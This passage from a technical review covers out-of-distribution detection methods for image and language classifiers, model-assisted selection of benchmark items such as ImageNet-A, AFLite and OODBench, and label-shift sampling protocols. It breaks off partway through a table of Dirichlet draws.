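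A small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks made similar errors. Their logit scores separated ImageNet pictures from photographs of striped surfaces no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, surface textures, and the plants and animals of iNaturalist), maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average false-positive rate of 66.5% at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95).

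One of their examples is weaker. The language model BART was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and MSP accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. That dataset uses the same three labels as the training set. If BART labels these pairs correctly, its confidence is justified, and the example shows only that MSP doesn't detect the change of style.

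### Distance from the training features

Before its final layer computes the logits, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. A common feature score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the feature list, μ_c is its average for known class c, and Σ describes how the training features vary around those averages. Being 2 units from the average adds 4 to the distance in a direction where the variance is 1, but only 1 in a direction where the variance is 4. A large distance counts as a sign of novelty.

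Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly labelled about 95% of test images from those classes. When they used dogs as the unseen class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Fur would be enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

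*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the missing information is present until the last step, where training has given some features small weights that help separate the known classes but discard information about unseen ones. Its detector uses the features from both before and after this weighting and outperformed earlier methods.

To estimate how well a feature-based method could possibly detect OOD images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of a particular OOD set, then tested it on held-out images from both. They call it an oracle because it learns from labelled OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder sets, and they treat these as errors that no feature-based method could avoid. But a more flexible classifier might find differences that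 a linear one misses, so some of these errors may be avoidable.

Real detectors performed much worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any given OOD set. Li and colleagues kept only the features' first 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, choosing whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

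But they had used the OOD images to find the components and to decide how many to keep. Components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images clearly worse. An engineer therefore can't tell which components to keep without knowing what kind of OOD data the model will receive.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports the same kind of gap for a different signal, the change in a network's representation when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier with access to the OOD labels reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known data matched it. In the hardest case, where the unseen class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.88.

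Novel inputs do not always lie further from the training data than familiar ones. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) tested this assumption on language models with four tasks. Treating a larger Mahalanobis distance as a sign of novelty gave a mean AUROC of 0.575. The AUROC was below 0.5 on toxic chat and hate speech, where the OOD texts tended to lie closer to the training data than the ID texts did. Choosing for each task whether a larger or smaller distance indicated novelty raised the mean to 0.625, but required labelled examples.

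### Ensembles, outlier exposure and other remedies

Logit and feature scores fail in different ways, so combining them could help. Li and colleagues added MSP to Mahalanobis distance after putting both on the same scale. The sum did better than either score on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A combined score can't separate a dog from a cat if the network gives both the same features, because their logits are then the same too.

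**Ensembles** combine several networks trained on the same data. They and related Bayesian methods divide uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks

If every network gives a blurred pet 50% for each label, all the uncertainty is within the individual networks. If one network is sure that a frog is a cat and another is sure that it is a dog, most of the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. Disagreement therefore looks like a better sign of novelty, but Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the training set grows, while frogs remain just as novel. They tested a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it got worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary model.

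That experiment favors their argument, because enough data will determine the weights of a single linear layer. Large networks may still disagree about frogs however many pets they are trained on, because the pets don't determine their outputs for frogs. But the networks may also agree on a wrong answer, and the ensemble will then give that answer high confidence.

**Outlier exposure** shows the classifier examples of other things during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The training loss has two terms:

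L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term rewards correct labels for known images x. In the second, x′ is an image from an auxiliary set of outliers, u gives every known class the same probability, and α sets the weight of this term. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier would learn to give each class a probability of 50% for pictures of furniture. The auxiliary images are only a stand-in, because it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those that will arrive later (*AP-OOD*, 2026).

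Li and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most of the test sets with unseen classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The classifier's accuracy on known classes under covariate shift also fell by more than 10%.

The outliers usually come from another dataset, and *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that models tend to learn the difference in style between the two datasets instead of the difference in classes. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) removes most of the style difference by taking both its 100 known classes and its 800 outlier classes from ImageNet. In this setup, standard outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 69.2% on the OOD test sets. A new variant lowered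 this to 63.6% but also lowered AUROC from 85.8% to 80.8%.

**An extra class** lets a classifier label an input as "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unseen". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups. The extra class works if its training examples resemble the novel inputs the classifier will later receive, but nobody can list those in advance for applications such as self-driving cars.

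Scale helps more consistently. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on images from the internet. With the largest logit as the score, FPR95 fell further, from 80.4% to 44.8%. Li and colleagues accept that broad training generally improves detection. Yet even for the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best real detector did worse.

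### Why a low likelihood does not mean novelty

A generative model's likelihood can also fail as a measure of novelty, even though the model learns the distribution p(x) of its training images and a novel image should have a low p(x). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that computes the density of an image exactly. They trained it on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. It assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 images, at 2.389 bits per dimension compared with 3.464, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model did the same. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

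Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, put the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers below 10%, far worse than chance. They explain it with a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022). If P is the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and M the model, then

average log-likelihood of P − average log-likelihood of Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

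KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution, and H is entropy, roughly how varied and complex the images are. A well-fitted model has a small KL(P‖M) and a large KL(Q‖M), which favours the in-distribution images. But house numbers are simple images with a low H(Q), and the difference in entropy can outweigh the difference in fit.

Kim and Yoon checked this by adding faint random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. With enough noise the AUROC came close to 1, although the pictures still showed house numbers. In another test they replaced the pictures with pure noise, which they made stronger when a separate network judged the original image less similar to the training set. Detection worked about as well as when they added the noise to the pictures, so the model was responding mainly to the amount of noise.

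Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes competing explanations: low-level features shared by many datasets, errors in the estimated density, or the fact that the densest region of a distribution may contain few typical samples. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Stretching the scale tenfold around a point reduces the density there to a tenth, although the data have not changed. One reversible change of coordinates can give every point the same density, and another can reverse the order of likely and unlikely points.

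Li and colleagues add that p(x) is only one of the two densities needed to judge whether x is OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which a change of coordinates doesn't affect. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, OOD values follow one centred on 2, and both have a variance of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the ID values perfectly, and its densities give an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred on −100 fits them badly but gives 0.92, the highest any score can achieve here. The accurate model assigns the same density to −2 and 2, though OOD values are far more common at 2. Calculating the ratio requires someone to specify the OOD distribution.

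A model also can't determine which level of detail matters for novelty. In another example from the same paper, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks breeds may give any particular dog a hundredth of the likelihood of any particular cat. By that measure an ordinary dog is more novel than an ordinary cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither, such as frogs.

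### Unseen classes and changes in lighting

Changes other than a new class can also affect a model's internal signals. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (Oda, 2026) compared three kinds of CIFAR-10 batches: ordinary pictures of five known classes, pictures of the same classes with photometric changes such as different brightness or colour, and batches in which half of the images came from unseen classes. MSP, Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, which combines all the logits, separated the batches with unseen classes from the ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00, but from the photometrically changed ones with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57.

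The detectors' scores responded to unusual images but barely distinguished an unusual class from unusual lighting. The exact figures depend on how strongly Oda altered the images, since a change too slight to affect the scores would leave the AUROC the same as for ordinary images. With a larger encoder and 50 known classes from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was somewhat higher, at 0.65 to 0.68. Oda had not trained the first encoder to ignore such changes, and an encoder trained to do so might also do better.

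*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports a similar failure. When weather or sensor noise affected both known and unseen classes, detectors that rely on information about the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. Internal signals are also unreliable for detecting covariate shift. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), they performed close to chance on small changes of appearance and better on large ones, such as artistic renditions.

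Oda's alternative uses true labels. It takes a reference batch and a new batch, and trains one classifier to guess from an image x alone which batch z it came from. Another classifier makes the same guess from the image and its label y. The method follows from an identity that Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, explains in more detail:

I(z; x, y) = I(z; x) + I(z; y | x)

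I stands for mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. The first term on the right is the information the image gives about its batch, and the second is the information the label adds. Darkening a picture of a cat doesn't change its label, so the second term stays near zero. It was higher for the batches with unseen classes, whose images all had the label "other". This measure separated new classes from photometric changes with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100.

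The comparison with MSP is uneven, as Oda acknowledges, because MSP gets a single image and no label. It would be convenient to replace the true labels with the classifier's own predictions, but Oda shows that this can't work. A prediction g(x) is computed from the image, so anyone who has the image already has all the information in the prediction:

I(z; g(x) | x) = 0

If the classifier labels a picture of a frog "dog", the label adds no information about the batch beyond what is already in the picture. The argument applies only to pseudo-labels computed from the input alone. Oda explicitly excludes labels from a person, another sensor or a later outcome, which can add information.

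The argument also doesn't show that a detector needs labels to tell a frog from a darkened cat, since the picture may contain all the necessary information and people can usually see the difference. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) provides some evidence that detectors can improve. On a test that required separating known classes in unusual styles from unseen classes, most existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69, while a new method that checks how an object's parts fit together reached 0.80.

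Oda's measure can also miss a new class. If the first classifier could recognise every frog from its picture, the label "other" would add no information, and the second term would be zero even though the class is new. Oda therefore treats a low value as inconclusive when the images alone are enough to identify the batch.

### Good detectors and the definition of novelty

Internal signals work well on many benchmarks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large network trained to recognise the ImageNet-1K classes. The best detector for each set had an FPR95 of 1.2% on plants from iNaturalist and 16.9% on NINCO, a set of unseen classes from which people had removed known ones. These results make it hard to accept Li and colleagues' claim that the whole approach of using internal signals is misguided.

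But the results depend heavily on which unseen classes the evaluator picks. Rozumnyi and colleagues also collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. These images are unusually hard, since people had mistaken them for known classes, and the best FPR95 on them was 65.0%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found an even larger gap with networks that specialise in one kind of image. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the features of a more broadly trained network, accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images of unseen classes from the same domain.

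Rozumnyi and colleagues could nearly solve their hard set by using the names of the classes in the test. They used SigLIP2, a model that compares images with text, and scored each image by whether it matched the names of known classes better than a list of other names. The FPR95 fell from 51.3% with a list of similar classes written by a language model to 6.0% with the names of the 522 classes actually in the test. As in the oracle experiments, the model's features contained most of the necessary information, but using it required knowing what the novel images would show.

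A model's internal signals can still help detect novelty, even though they don't measure novelty itself. But if the best EVA02-L detector had also defined novelty, the 65% of hard images it missed would have counted as familiar instead of as errors.

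## Choosing test items with the help of a model

A model can influence a test of novelty even when it isn't used to define what counts as novel. For example, a benchmark's builder might know the true class of every photograph in a large collection but keep only those that are difficult for a particular classifier. Every label would be correct, but the choice of photographs would depend on the classifier.

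Benchmark builders use models to help choose test items because randomly chosen items soon become too easy. If every good model gets 95% of a test right, only the other 5% can distinguish between them, and some of that 5% will be labelling mistakes. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, note that language models had already passed the human baseline on several standard benchmarks. Searching for harder items by hand is slow when one class may have tens of thousands of candidate photographs.

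The first classifier in the ten-image example gave the five pets confidences between 0.55 and 0.95. It gave the five frogs 0.92, 0.85, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, for an AUROC of 0.72. Another classifier that gave the pets the same confidences but reversed the order of the frogs' confidences, from 0.40 up to 0.92, would also have an AUROC of 0.72.

To make the test harder, a builder keeps only the two frogs that drew the highest confidence from the first classifier. The first classifier then ranks 3 of 10 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.30, while the rival ranks all 10 correctly and scores 1.0. If the builder had filtered with the rival, the scores would be reversed. The labels still meet the independence requirement, since neither classifier determines what counts as a frog, but the test makes two equally good classifiers look very different.

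### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two test sets of images filtered using ResNet-50. ImageNet-A contains difficult pictures of known classes, and ImageNet-O contains pictures of unseen classes.

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, favouring those where a mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each. They deleted a picture if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 pictures for each kind of confusion, so that one common mistake would not dominate the set. Graduate students then picked out clear pictures that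 showed only one class.

Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students kept 80. The finished set has 7,500 pictures across all classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could label about 90% of them correctly.

The 2,000 pictures in ImageNet-O come from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way as ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the known classes, kept pictures to which a ResNet-50 confidently gave a known label, and again selected clear ones by hand. They used the class list to define novelty and MSP to choose among the novel pictures. A known-class picture mislabeled as a novel class would also get high confidence, so this kind of filter tends to collect ID contamination, which is known-class content in a test set labelled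 as novel.

The selected pictures were also hard for networks that had not been used to filter them. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of standard pictures of the 200 classes correctly, but on ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 got only about 2% right and the much older AlexNet 1.8%. On ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below the chance level of 16.7%, which is the share of OOD pictures in the test. Difficulty does not always transfer between models. Earlier work on text had found that examples chosen to fool the language model BERT did not reliably fool the weaker GPT-1.

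Most of these image networks had trained only on ImageNet-1K, however, so they could share weaknesses from that data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%. Pretraining on photographs of scenes did not help.

Newer architectures then began to do better. Res2Net, a ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks, reached 22.4% on ImageNet-A. The largest version of DeiT, a vision transformer, reached 28.2% on ImageNet-A and 24.8% on ImageNet-O. These results go no further than early 2021, so they show how hard the sets were at the time but are a poor guide to current models.

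A newer network may also outscore ResNet-50 partly because it differs from that network. The filter removed every picture that its two networks got right, including by lucky guesses, and kept those they got wrong by bad luck. A different network of equal ability would make some different errors and so score higher. The rise from 19.0% for a small DeiT to 28.2% for the larger one is better evidence of progress, since both differ from the filter networks in much the same way. Measuring how much the selection disadvantages the filter networks requires repeating it with other filters.

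### AFLite with 18 different filters

Phang and colleagues chose language test items with AFLite, an algorithm that removes examples whose labels are easy to predict from one model's internal representation. Earlier researchers had applied it to whole datasets before dividing them into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues modified it so that the filter never trains on evaluation examples.

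They first trained the filtering model, which they call the adversary, on a small part of the task's training data. The adversary then converted every other example x into a list of numbers, Φ(x). AFLite works on these lists in rounds:

1. Split the remaining training examples at random into two parts, and train a simple classifier on one part. Do this many times.
2. Use each classifier to predict the labels of the training examples in the other part and of all the remaining evaluation examples.
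3. Give each example i a predictability score, p̃(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i.
4. Delete every evaluation example whose score is at least τ. Also delete the training examples with the highest scores at or above τ, up to a limit of k.
5. Start a new round, unless the last one deleted fewer than k training examples or the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

If τ is 0.75, AFLite deletes an example that 8 of 10 classifiers label correctly and keeps one that only 7 do. In most cases, the first round alone deleted more than half of the evaluation set.

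Phang and colleagues ran the experiment on four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used each of 18 language models both as an adversary and as a model under test, with separate copies for filtering and testing, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

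Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the version filtered with the strongest adversary, DeBERTa-RTD-Large, no model scored above 45%, while guessing would score about 33%. The two common-sense tests also became harder, although most models stayed far above chance.

On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak adversary keeps the examples where those shortcuts fail, which other weak models also get wrong. A strong adversary may label those examples correctly and remove them.

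The ranking of the models changed with the adversary, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their order also varied. These changes may mean that filtering favours some models over others, but they could also be noise. If 18 models fall within 10 percentage points, adjacent models are on average about 0.6 points apart, while a score of 40% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Noise probably explains much of the change on MNLI, but knowing this doesn't help an evaluator decide which model is better.

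When the adversary and the tested model shared a pretrained base, almost every model ranked several places lower than it did on the full set, and none ranked higher. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Noise can't explain this pattern. The tested copy had learned the task separately from the filtering copy, so sharing a base was enough to produce a handicap.

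The filter also tended to keep disputed examples. Five people had labelled each validation example in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets' builders had accepted an example if at least three agreed. The stronger the adversary, the lower the agreement on the examples that remained. Agreement was consistently high on the examples AFLite deleted in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

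Mislabelled examples alone would produce this pattern. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 examples have the wrong label, and that a filter keeps every example where a model disagrees with the label. A model that classifies 90% of the other 9,800 correctly makes 980 errors. If it also gives the true answer to all 200 mislabelled examples, these make up 200 of the 1,180 examples kept, or 17%, compared with 2% before filtering. With a model that is 95% accurate, the share rises to 29%. A more accurate filtering model therefore leaves a test with a higher proportion of wrong labels, and the best models tested on it lose marks for correct answers.

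People can have good reasons to read a sentence differently, so discarding every disputed example is not necessarily right. Plain accuracy counts only one answer as correct, even when people split three to two. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and testing whether a model predicts how people's answers divide.

Builders can also ask people to write examples that fool a model. ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, used BERT-Large as the target in its first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. In those later rounds, most of the 18 models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. This looks like the same handicap, although Phang and colleagues caution that only two of their 18 models were targets in the human-written datasets.

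### OODBench and the limits of class lists

*OODBench* applies model-based selection to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It also gives reasons to stop defining OOD data as data from unseen classes. These models learn from huge collections of pictures and text, so they have no fixed list of known classes. The developers of most leading models don't publish the training data, so an evaluator can't confirm that a class is absent. Even very rare classes might appear in the data, and may have little to do with what the models will face in use.

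These are serious objections to a test that relies only on rare class names. Instead of using a class list, *OODBench* counts an object as OOD if models are unlikely to have learned it well, either because it is a minor part of the scene and unrelated to the main subject, or because it has an unusual form, as with a skateboard made of cake.

To find such objects, the benchmark's builders took labelled pictures from two general collections, COCO and LVIS, and two driving collections, nuScenes and Cityscapes. They scored each pair of a picture and an object name with CLIP and BLIP-2, contrastive models trained to match pictures with text. A model flags a pair if its score is below 0.05 or if another object name scores higher for the same picture. Pairs flagged by both models go into the hard group, OOD-H, and pairs flagged by only one go into the simple group, OOD-S. The benchmark has about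 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple yes-or-no samples.

As written, the ranking rule is strict enough to flag familiar objects. In an ordinary photograph of a cat beside a dog, only one name can score highest unless the scores tie, so the rule flags the other animal.

The mathematical case for the scores is that an ideally trained contrastive model would give picture x and caption c the score

f*(x,c) = τ log[p(c|x)/p(c)] + b(x)

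τ is a constant of the training method, unrelated to AFLite's threshold, and b(x) is an offset for the picture. The logarithm measures how much more likely the caption is for this picture than in general. But these probabilities describe CLIP's or BLIP-2's training data, which may differ from the tested model's. The offset cancels only when comparing two captions for the same picture, so applying one threshold to all pictures tests the offset along with the logarithm.

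The tested models did much worse on the flagged pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ordinary pairs to 73.4% on the simple group and 65.1% on the hard group, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison exaggerates the fall because the builders had excluded every flagged pair from the ordinary group, which made it easier than an unfiltered sample.

The results did not depend much on which contrastive models were used for filtering. When the builders replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two similar models, GroupViT and LiT, the accuracy of four tested models on COCO changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points, though Gemini and InternVL2 swapped places in the ranking. There is also no obvious sign of the shared-base handicap. According to *OODBench*, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL both use a CLIP image encoder and InternVL2 does not, but their accuracy fell by 22 and 24 points, compared with 32 for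 InternVL2.

The number of filters is a weaker part of the design because the builders chose it using results from the models that the benchmark was supposed to measure. They tried one to four filters and compared the tested models' scores. Accuracy was highest with one filter, fell with two, and rose again for most models with three. They chose two, reasoning that this came closest to the models' own OOD distribution. They also chose the 0.05 threshold after comparing scores from Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the tested models.

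### Does falling accuracy show that data are novel?

*OODBench* tries to confirm that its pairs are OOD. For models with documented training data, it repeats the selection on COCO's training pictures and checks whether any text that accompanied a picture in training mentioned the flagged object. The estimated overlap is no more than 5% for 49 of 50 models, even allowing for sampling error. Only 27 meet a stricter limit of 2%.

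This shows that training text rarely mentions minor objects in those particular pictures, but the objects may still be familiar, since a model may have learned what a book looks like from thousands of other pictures. The 50 models are also far from independent, as seven of them are InternVL2.5 in different sizes.

The training data of closed models are secret, so the builders relied on changes in accuracy instead. They showed that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini fell by more than chance could explain, and that the falls were similar to those of open models. But the open reference group contained only InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, and the difference between those two set the limit for what counted as similar. GPT-4o's fall differed from the average for those two models by 4.7 to 6.1 percentage points, within the limit of 7.0.

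A larger reference group would not rescue the argument, because models also make errors on inputs that are not novel, such as familiar objects that are small, blurred or half hidden. *OODBench* itself contains the counterexample. Its builders used an object detector to find COCO objects that were hard to recognise but that they regarded as in-distribution, and they tested nine models on these as well:

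| Model | Ordinary pairs | OOD-H pairs | Hard in-distribution pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.9% | 74.5% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 92.7% | 76.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 97.0% | 82.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.5% | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 97.0% | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 70.5% | 82.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.8% | 65.2% | 85.1% |
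| Gemini | 91.9% | 66.8% | 85.9% |

Every model did worse on the hard in-distribution pairs than on the ordinary ones, and five of the nine did even worse on them than on the OOD-H pairs. Since the hard pairs are in-distribution, a fall in accuracy does not prove novelty.

*OODBench* counters that the two groups behave differently. Performance falls more uniformly across models on OOD-H pairs, and the models with the largest drops on one group tend not to have the largest drops on the other. The groups also share only 206 samples, about 4% of the COCO hard group. This is good evidence that the object detector and the contrastive models pick out different kinds of difficulty. It doesn't establish that either kind is novel, because small objects in the background could also cause a uniform fall. *OODBench* is better evidence of how often vision-language models overlook such objects than of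 what their training data lacked.

The scores on LVIS, which has many fine-grained object categories, make *OODBench*'s human checks more important. All ten models in the main comparison scored below 50% on the hard LVIS pairs. The benchmark asks whether a picture contains an object and then whether it does not, so a model that always answered "no" would score exactly 50%. To score lower, a model must often answer both questions as if the object were absent. Every model may be missing an object that is there, but the object may also be almost invisible, or the label may be wrong. *OODBench* describes its human verification as minimal, with people inspecting a sample of the results.

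### Safeguards for model-assisted selection

The most direct protection is to filter with models unrelated to those being tested. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure a set's difficulty, and their results suggest extending this advice to any model with the same pretrained base. Using a different architecture is not always enough, since most of the networks that struggled with ImageNet-A were trained on the same images as the model used to filter it. Outsiders often can't tell which data or components closed models share.

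Using several dissimilar filters reduces the influence of any one of them. An evaluator can build a separate test set with each filter and check whether the models rank the same on each. Combining the filters into one set is more convenient but doesn't allow this comparison. If the combined set keeps only items that every filter gets wrong, mislabelled items will survive especially often, because good models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Phang and colleagues expect a mix of filters to make rankings more stable, but also to require more resources and leave disputed labels unresolved.

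A model can also propose candidates for people to accept or reject under a rule written in advance, such as requiring that the picture clearly show an unseen class. This keeps the model's mistakes out of the labels, but the model still influences the selection. For example, the students who chose the 80 dragonflies never considered the roughly 72,000 photographs that ResNet-50 had already removed.

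Sampling can limit that influence while still supplying many hard cases. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 frogs as confusing. The evaluator draws 500 of the confusing frogs and 450 of the other 9,000 instead of discarding the rest. If a detector detects 40% of the confusing frogs and 95% of the others, weighting each group by its original size gives a detection rate of 89.5% for the whole collection. The unweighted rate would be 66%.

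When the builder has already discarded the easy items, an unfiltered control set can help show whether the filter affected the comparison between models. The control set should come from the same source and go through the same human checks, but no model should choose its items. If two models score about the same on the control set but far apart on the filtered one, the filter may have caused the gap. The control set alone can't confirm this, because one model may be better at rare, difficult cases that a random sample hardly contains. Testing with another filter would help distinguish the two explanations.

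The people who check the items should not see any model's answers. Someone who knows that a model called a frog a dog may look for a reason to agree with the model, or may accept a poor picture because the model's mistake is entertaining. Mixing filtered and control items in random order makes it harder for checkers to guess which is which, and collecting several independent labels for each item reveals disagreements. Blind checking can correct labels and remove unidentifiable pictures, but it cannot recover items that the filter has already discarded.

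## Changing the mix of classes: label-shift protocols

A classifier's accuracy can change a great deal without a single unfamiliar picture arriving. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of dogs and 60% of cats correctly. These figures are its recalls, and its accuracy is their average, weighted by each animal's share q(y) of the test pictures:

accuracy = Σ_y q(y) · recall(y)

At the dog shelter, where nine in ten pictures show dogs, the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%. At a cat rescue with the opposite mix, it is 63.5%.

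A label-shift protocol produces such changes deliberately. The experimenter starts with a pool of labelled pictures, sets the target proportions q(y), and draws pictures at random within each class until the test set has those proportions. This random sampling keeps p(x|y) the same as in the pool, as label shift requires. The experimenter knows the size of the shift before running any model. For example, going from 50% dogs to 90% dogs changes each animal's share by 40 percentage points.

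For a fixed classifier, the formula makes most of this sampling unnecessary. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the error rate is linear in q(y), because label shift leaves the recalls unchanged. An evaluator who has measured the recalls can therefore calculate the accuracy for every mix. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that the accuracy cannot fall below the lowest recall. Here the minimum is 60%, when every picture shows a cat. Evaluators need resampled test sets mainly for methods whose output depends on the whole batch, such as those that estimate the new class proportions or adapt the classifier to them.

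### Changing one class

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* defines three sampling schemes that many later papers use. Two of the schemes change the proportion of a single class.

**Knock-out shift** removes a fraction δ of the examples of one class. If the class had a share p_k, its new share is

(1 − δ) p_k / (1 − δ p_k)

With ten equal classes and δ = 0.5, the share of the chosen class falls from 10% to 5.3%, and each of the others rises to 10.5%. The paper removes the examples from the training and validation data and leaves the test data unchanged. In that version, δ must stay below 1, because a class with no training examples would be an unseen class.

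**Tweak-one shift** gives one class a share ρ and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes:

q(k) = ρ,  q(y) = (1 − ρ)/(K − 1) for every other class y

With ten classes and ρ = 0.55, the other nine classes each make up 5% of the data. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the paper raised ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over all ten choices of the class to change. Averaging matters because a classifier may perform well when trucks are overrepresented but badly when cats are.

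Both schemes suit questions about one class, such as what happens to a diagnostic model when a disease becomes common. The results are easy to plot against the size of the shift. But the proportions of the other classes stay fixed relative to each other, so neither scheme produces mixes in which several classes become common while others nearly disappear.

### Drawing mixes at random

The third scheme, **Dirichlet shift**, draws the whole mix at random. The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. With the same concentration parameter α for every class, its density is

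f(q) ∝ Π_y q(y)^(α − 1)

At α = 1 every mix is equally likely. Smaller values favour mixes dominated by a few classes, and larger values favour nearly equal shares. The ten-class draws below come from Zhang and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the distribution's variance, gives the typical distance of a class's share from 10%.

| α | One draw (share of each class, in %) | Standard deviation of a share |
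|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8, 0.3, 23.9, 14.4, 0.0, 0.0, 0.2, 44.3, 16.1, 0.0 | 21 points |
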